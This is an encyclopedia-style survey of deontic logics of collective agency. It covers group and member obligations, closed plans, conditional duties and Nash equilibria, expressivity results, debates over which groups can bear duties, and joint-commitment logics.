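If Angela and Bob both swim out, the person survives whatever Charlotte does. Each of their other joint actions fails in at least one case and never does better, so as a pair they ought to see to it that both of them swim out. If Bob and Charlotte take the dinghy together, the person survives whatever Angela does, and none of their other joint actions guarantees that. So Bob and Charlotte ought to take the dinghy, and therefore ought to see to it that Angela and Bob do not both swim out, which contradicts the first pair's obligation. Kooi and Tamminga describe Bob as wearing two hats, since he has to swim as a member of one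 pair and take the dinghy as a member of the other.

The argument for separate groups does not apply here, because Bob cannot do his part in both plans at once. Each pair has its obligation because it treats the third person's choice as unknown and looks for a rescue that does not depend on it.

The trio includes everyone, so it faces no uncertainty about what others will do. All four outcomes worth 1 are optimal, and Angela and Bob both swim in two of them but not in the other two. The trio therefore ought to save the person, but has no obligation to see to it that Angela and Bob both swim, or to see to it that they don't both swim. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that whenever two subgroups have contradictory obligations about A, no group that contains them both has an obligation about A either way, since any such obligation would contradict one of the subgroups' obligations.

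As an individual, Angela ought to swim out, since swimming is sometimes better than staying ashore and never worse, and so dominates it. Charlotte ought to take the dinghy for the same reason. Neither of Bob's choices dominates the other, so he has no duty to make one rather than the other. If Angela and Charlotte do their duty, the person survives whichever of them Bob joins, even though one of the two pairs fails in its obligation.

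### Conditional duties and Nash equilibrium

Bob's difficulty would disappear if he knew what the others were doing. Tamminga's *Nash Equilibria in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2010) introduced permissions that depend on what others do, of the form "if group H were to perform this action, then, in the interest of group F, group G may perform that one". In the fuller version of 2013, he added conditional obligations. He also replaced average utilities with a preference ranking of outcomes for each group, which need not derive from its members' rankings. These rankings must be complete, so they still exclude the partial preferences that Bartha had in mind.

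To evaluate a conditional, one holds H's action fixed and compares G's actions across everything the remaining agents might do. G ought to perform an action if it dominates every alternative, and may perform it if it does at least as well as every alternative. On the one-lane road, if the second driver were to stay, the first ought to swerve. Even if the second driver does stay, it doesn't follow that the first ought to swerve without qualification, because an unconditional obligation has to hold whatever the second driver might have done.

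On these definitions, agents cannot count on each other even to do their duty. Suppose the case of Whiff and Poof is changed so that the outcome is worth 7 instead of 0 when only Poof pushes. Poof now ought to push, since pushing gives 10 rather than 0 if Whiff pushes and 7 rather than 6 if Whiff does not. If Poof pushes, Whiff ought to push too. But Whiff has no unconditional duty to push, because if Poof failed to push, Whiff's pushing would reduce the value from 6 to 0. Many people would disagree and think that Whiff may count on Poof to do the right thing.

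Unconditional permission is stricter than the everyday notion of permission. On the one-lane road, neither driver is unconditionally permitted to swerve or to stay, although both actions are optimal in Horty's terms. The conditional permissions are easier to accept, and Tamminga needs only them for his main result.

That result concerns the Nash equilibrium, a central concept of game theory. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get an outcome she strictly prefers by changing only her own action. Tamminga translates games into models of his logic and proves that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player may, in her own interest, do her part in it if all the others do theirs. With the others' actions fixed, there is only one case to consider, so "may" here means that none of her alternatives leads to an outcome she prefers.

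In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Dora defects, Carla may defect in her own interest, because she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true of Dora if Carla defects, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because if Dora cooperates, Carla gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. In Regan's original case, if both agents care only about the shared value, there are two equilibria: both push, or neither does. These are also the two outcomes in which both agents satisfy act utilitarianism.

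Game theorists may object that what people prefer and what they ought to do are different things, since a debtor may prefer not to pay. Tamminga answers that the preferences in his models are extrinsic, meaning that they result from a judgment, based on reasons, about what is better. Not feeling like paying is an intrinsic preference, which his models exclude. He grants that someone might still have promised to do what she judges to be worse, and he sets such cases aside by assuming a moral theory on which only consequences make actions right.

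The translation from games covers only the interests of single players and treats larger groups as indifferent between all outcomes, because an ordinary game doesn't specify what a group prefers. Tamminga therefore also proposes adding a ranking for every group and dividing the players into teams. An outcome is then a cooperative Nash equilibrium if each team is permitted, in its own interest, to do its part when the other teams do theirs. The only equilibrium is mutual defection if Carla and Dora are each a team of one, but mutual cooperation if they form a single team that ranks outcomes by its members' average payoff.

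## From a group's obligation to what each member must do (2017–2026)

A team that ranks outcomes as a single player still has to act through its members. If several joint actions are equally good, each member needs to know which one the others have in mind. In *Collective Obligations, Group Plans and Individual Actions*, Tamminga and Hein Duijf (2017) address this by having the members adopt a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks use such plans to define a member obligation as what a person must do, under an adopted plan, to help the group meet its obligation.

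### Plans and member obligations

Suppose someone is drowning, and Angela and Bob can each swim out or go to a motor dinghy. They save the person if they both swim or both take the dinghy, but not if they choose differently.

| | Bob swims | Bob takes the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela takes the boat | 0 | 1 |

As with the two drivers on the one-lane road, both actions are optimal for each person. The pair ought to see to it that they do the same thing, but neither Angela nor Bob has an individual duty to swim or to take the boat.

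Tamminga and Hindriks suppose that the two people can talk. The two people then ask which combination of actions is best for them as a pair, and settle on one. Philosophers call this we-reasoning, and economists call it team reasoning. A group plan is a non-empty set of optimal group actions that the members agree to carry out. Once the members have adopted it, they all know that they have, they all know that they all know, and so on. If the plan is that both swim, Angela's member obligation is to swim.

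Tamminga and Hindriks assume that people who adopt a plan aimed at a morally significant outcome are obliged to do their parts. The logic does not prove that Angela must follow the plan. The assumption is plausible, but it makes member obligations depend on the existence of a plan. If Angela and Bob never agree on one and the person drowns, the pair has failed in its duty, but neither has broken a member obligation. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. Tamminga and Hindriks mention her view, but their definitions include no duty to form a plan.

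An agent can meet her individual obligation without meeting her member obligation. Angela meets her individual obligation by performing any action that is optimal for her, such as taking the boat. But if she and Bob have agreed to swim, taking the boat breaks the plan.

A member can also meet her member obligation without meeting her individual one. In the case where either Angela or Bob can make the rescue alone, Angela has an individual obligation to swim. If the plan is that Bob takes the boat while she stays ashore, she meets her member obligation by staying but violates her individual one. Tamminga and Hindriks conclude that the reasons for either obligation may outweigh the reasons for the other.

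This clash is milder than it sounds, because Angela's individual duty is determined as if Bob's choice were still open, even after he has agreed to go. In Tamminga's conditional terms, if Bob takes the boat, Angela may swim or stay. Swimming helps only if Bob breaks the agreement, so how much it matters depends on how far she trusts him.

### Why a plan must be closed

A plan may contain several joint actions, in which case a member meets her obligation by doing her part in any one of them. The group can therefore fail even when every member meets her obligation. For example, the plan "both swim or both take the boat" contains only optimal actions, but if Angela swims and Bob takes the boat, each meets the member obligation and the person drowns.

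Tamminga and Hindriks therefore want plans to be closed. Take any two joint actions in the plan, and replace one member's part in the first with the same member's part in the second. If the result is always in the plan too, the plan is closed. (John Nash used the same condition in 1951 under the name interchangeability.)

When every member follows a closed plan, the group meets its obligation. Starting from any joint action in the plan, we can replace the members' parts one at a time with what each member actually does. Each replacement gives another joint action in the plan, so what the members actually do together is also in the plan. Their joint action is therefore optimal, because the plan contains only optimal actions.

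A plan with a single joint action is always closed. In the swim-or-boat rescue, no other plans are closed, so Angela and Bob have to pick one method. In the rescue that either can make alone, "Bob goes, and Angela does as she likes" is closed, but "exactly one of us goes" is not, because it allows each of them to stay ashore, and if both do, nobody goes.

A plan can be safe without being closed. If every combination of swimming and boating saved the person, the plan "both swim or both take the boat" could not fail, even though it leaves out the mixed combinations. Adding them would make the plan closed without changing what it permits either member to do, so requiring closure loses nothing.

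Closed plans also help locate fault. The two drivers can fail as a pair although neither violates an individual duty, but if a group adopts a closed plan and still fails, at least one member has broken the plan. Frank Jackson had denied the principle that a wrong group act must include a wrong individual act. Tamminga and Hindriks think his counterexample mixes several kinds of obligation, and that the principle can be read as true of members who have adopted a closed plan.

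### Do group obligations reduce to individual ones?

Individualists hold that claims about what a group ought to do reduce to claims about what its members ought to do, and collectivists deny this. Tamminga and Hindriks defend collectivism, but they concede a good deal to individualists by treating groups, as Horty does, as mere sets of people. They deny that a statement about a group's obligation is logically equivalent to a conjunction of statements about its members.

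The rescue examples show that a group's obligations can differ from its members' individual obligations. Angela and Bob can have a duty as a pair that neither has alone, and Angela can have a duty that the pair lacks. Member obligations are more promising for the individualist, since a group with a closed plan meets its obligation whenever all its members meet theirs. But the group can also meet its obligation when they don't. If Angela and Bob agree to swim and then both take the boat, the pair meets its obligation although both have broken theirs.

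An individualist may answer that member obligations still belong to individuals, which is all a reduction needs. Tamminga and Hindriks reply that a member obligation always refers to a plan made up of optimal group actions, so people have to reason from the group's obligation to their own. The reference to the group might be inessential if member obligations were just individual obligations, but they argue that the two differ because Angela can meet either kind of obligation without meeting the other.

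This argument works if "individual obligation" means Horty's dominance ought, but an individualist need not accept that restriction. In these models, the actions open to each person and the value of each outcome determine what every group ought to do, and someone could reasonably regard that as a sufficient reduction. Tamminga and Hindriks have shown that individuals' duties do not determine groups' duties, but other facts about individuals and outcomes still might.

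Individual duties may also be more complex than the ones they consider. De Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, suggests that when people say an unorganised group ought to do something, they are describing individual duties that are conditional on each other. On this view, in the swim-or-boat rescue, Angela ought to swim if Bob swims and take the boat if he takes it, and the same goes for Bob, so both comply exactly when they do the same thing.

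The case of Whiff and Poof is harder for this proposal. On Tamminga's account of conditional duties, each ought to match what the other does, so they can both comply by not pushing and still miss the best outcome. The individualist would need to make each duty conditional on something else, perhaps the other person's willingness to co-operate, which comes close to Regan's own theory.

### What talk of individuals cannot express

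A group obligation might be equivalent to some complicated statement about individuals, even if it is not equivalent to a simple conjunction. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) investigate this possibility in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency* by comparing 27 formal languages.

Their full language can express that a group performs an admissible (meaning optimal) action, that it sees to it that A, or that it ought to see to it that A. A language may allow each kind of statement for all groups, for individuals only, or not at all, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 languages. All of them can also express that something is settled, meaning that it holds whatever anyone does.

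Some of these languages have the same expressive power, so there are only 18 distinct levels. The overlap comes from an equivalence that can serve as a definition of group obligation:

G ought to see to it that A if and only if it is settled that, if G performs an admissible action, then A.

A language that can describe G's admissible actions can therefore already express G's obligations. But a language limited to agency and obligation cannot always express whether Angela performs an admissible action. That depends on what she does, whereas what she ought to do is the same whatever she does.

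Tamminga and colleagues prove that a language cannot express a statement by finding two models that agree on everything the language can express but differ on that statement. One of their pairs fits the rescue example. In the matching version, Angela and Bob save the person only if they do the same thing, while in the splitting version they do so only if one swims and the other takes the boat.

| | They do the same thing | They do different things |
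|---|---|---|
| Matching version | 1 | 0 |
| Splitting version | 0 | 1 |

Both actions are admissible for each person in either version, so neither Angela nor Bob has a duty to choose one over the other. Their abilities are also the same in both versions. Together they can guarantee that their actions match or that they don't, but neither can guarantee either result alone. The only difference is that the pair ought to match in one version and choose differently in the other. So a language that can express everything groups do, as well as individual admissibility and individual obligations, still cannot express what the pair ought to do.

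Group agency is likewise independent of individual agency. One of their models works like a committee of three that passes a motion when at least two members vote for it. Any two members can guarantee that it passes, but no single member can guarantee that it passes or that it fails. In the other model, a proposition is true when the first two people choose alike, and the third has no choice to make. No individual can guarantee that the proposition is true or that it is false, so statements about individual agency don't distinguish the models. But the first and third members can guarantee the result together only in the committee. The comparison needs three agents because, with two, the only group larger than one person is the whole group, which guarantees whatever is true.

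Tamminga and colleagues do not claim to have refuted reductionism. A reductionist could propose other models or truth conditions and prove that group obligations reduce to individual ones there. But they also report that adding background laws about individual agency and admissibility does not help the reductionist, because even then no statement in those terms is equivalent to "the group performs an admissible action".

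However, none of the 27 languages can express conditional obligations, and a single conditional obligation distinguishes the two rescues. If Bob swims, Angela ought to swim in the matching version and take the boat in the splitting version. Whether group obligations reduce to statements about individuals therefore depends on which statements about individuals are allowed, and the logic alone cannot determine that.

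### Which groups can have duties?

All these results assume that two strangers on a beach can have an obligation as a pair. Stephanie Collins disagrees. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of *Group Duties*, she argues that a group can have duties of its own only if it is a collective, meaning that it has a procedure for making group decisions, which its members are committed to following and which can take account of moral considerations. The United Kingdom is a collective. "Conservatives", taken across several countries, share goals and are disposed to work together for them but have no common procedure, so Collins calls them a coalition. She classes "the international community" as a mere combination of states.

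Collins takes the claim that the international community has a duty to bring peace to Syria to mean that each state has a duty to act in response to the others with a view to peace. In a coalition, such a duty includes reasoning on the presumption that the others will do their parts, whereas each member of a mere combination has to reason from its own position.

De Haan reaches a similar verdict about groups without a decision procedure, starting from the principle that only moral agents can have duties. A moral agent must be able to revise its aims in response to new reasons, without anyone else having the power to block those revisions at will. In de Haan's example, John notices that his boat is leaking oil and tries to give up his trip, but a neuroscientist with a device in John's brain stops him from changing his mind. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold John to moral duties, since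 responding to moral reasons is not up to him. According to de Haan, a group with only a shared goal, such as a riot mob, also lacks protection from such interference. An organised group may have this protection because its members have committed themselves to a procedure. Others, including Gunnar Björnsson and Bill Wringe, argue that groups can have irreducible duties without being agents.

Tamminga and Hindriks answer that treating any collection of people as a group is an idealisation that lets them study what group actions have in common, whether or not the members share an intention. They call their logic a first step and accept that relaxing its assumptions may change the results.

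How much would change depends on which assumption one relaxes. If only organised groups can have obligations, but the same joint actions remain open to them, every theorem that rules out conflict between groups still holds, because it applies to all sets of people, including organised ones. The examples of conflict would have to be rewritten so that Bob belongs to two organised pairs. If a group can do only what its procedure could lead it to decide, some of the theorems may fail. The proof that a group and its subgroup never have contradictory duties replaces some members' actions while keeping the others fixed, and the group's procedure might not allow it to choose the resulting combination.

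The two sides differ less than they seem to when people adopt plans. Collins requires little of a collective, and thinks that three friends at a beach who decide together where to have lunch probably qualify as one. Angela and Bob look much like these friends once they have talked and agreed to swim. The disagreement is mainly about the time before they agree, when Tamminga and Hindriks hold that the pair already has an obligation, from which its members work out a plan, while Collins holds that each can have only an individual duty to co-ordinate with the other.

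Collins's view is more natural for the two drivers, who have no way to decide anything together. A defender of the logic can say that "the pair ought to" only describes which joint actions are best and makes no demand on anyone. The theorems still hold on this reading, but it gives much less support to collectivism about moral responsibility, which Tamminga and Hindriks also want to defend.

### Knowledge, expected utility and joint commitment

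A group plan works only if the members know about it, but Horty's original definition of what an agent ought to do takes no account of knowledge. His later work addresses this with puzzles about a gambler and a hidden coin. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 paper reports two in addition to the one already described. In the first, a correct bet wins 10, declining also brings 10, and a wrong bet brings nothing. The gambler clearly ought to decline, but under the original definition she has no such duty, because the bet that happens to be correct is also optimal. In the second, only a correct bet brings anything, so she knows that she ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

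Horty's solution sorts actions into types. Betting on heads is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, even though its results differ. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid types by comparing actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In their 2021 paper, they add beliefs with probabilities and define a further ought, under which an agent ought to bring about whatever every action with the highest expected utility guarantees.

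Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's two logics cover only the obligations of single agents, and Horty's solution, as they describe it, also concerns what one agent knows. An extension to groups would have to settle whose knowledge counts. Suppose Angela knows that one of two boats leaks, and Bob knows that the other has no fuel. If they pooled what they know, they would see that they have to swim, but neither can see it alone. If obligations were based on pooled knowledge, a group could therefore be obliged to do something that no member knows to be required.

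Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, reinterpret the logic of pooled knowledge as a logic of joint commitment. They cite Horty and several of Tamminga's papers, but they take mainly the idea of agency from stit logic. People are jointly committed to A when they have arranged their choices so that together they see to it that A. A joint commitment to A therefore implies that A is true, unlike a group obligation, which the group may fail to fulfil. Their models assign no values to outcomes, so there is no dominance ranking from which to derive obligations.

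In these models, points stand for individual commitments, and lines and filled triangles connect the points of people who are committed together. Suppose Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If each pair agrees separately to come, the figure has three lines but no filled triangle, and the three people have no commitment as a group. If Carla declines in the group chat, she is committed to staying away, but if she never replies, the figure has no point for her and she has no commitment either way.

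Unlike plain agency in stit logic, a joint commitment extends to a larger group only if all its members are present in the figure, so a silent Carla is not a party to what the others agree. This condition is weaker than Collins's requirement of a decision procedure, but it does mean that not every set of people counts as jointly committed. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana also model how people make and change commitments. They leave unfaithful agents to future work, so their logic does not yet fully cover someone like Angela, who agrees to swim and then takes the boat.
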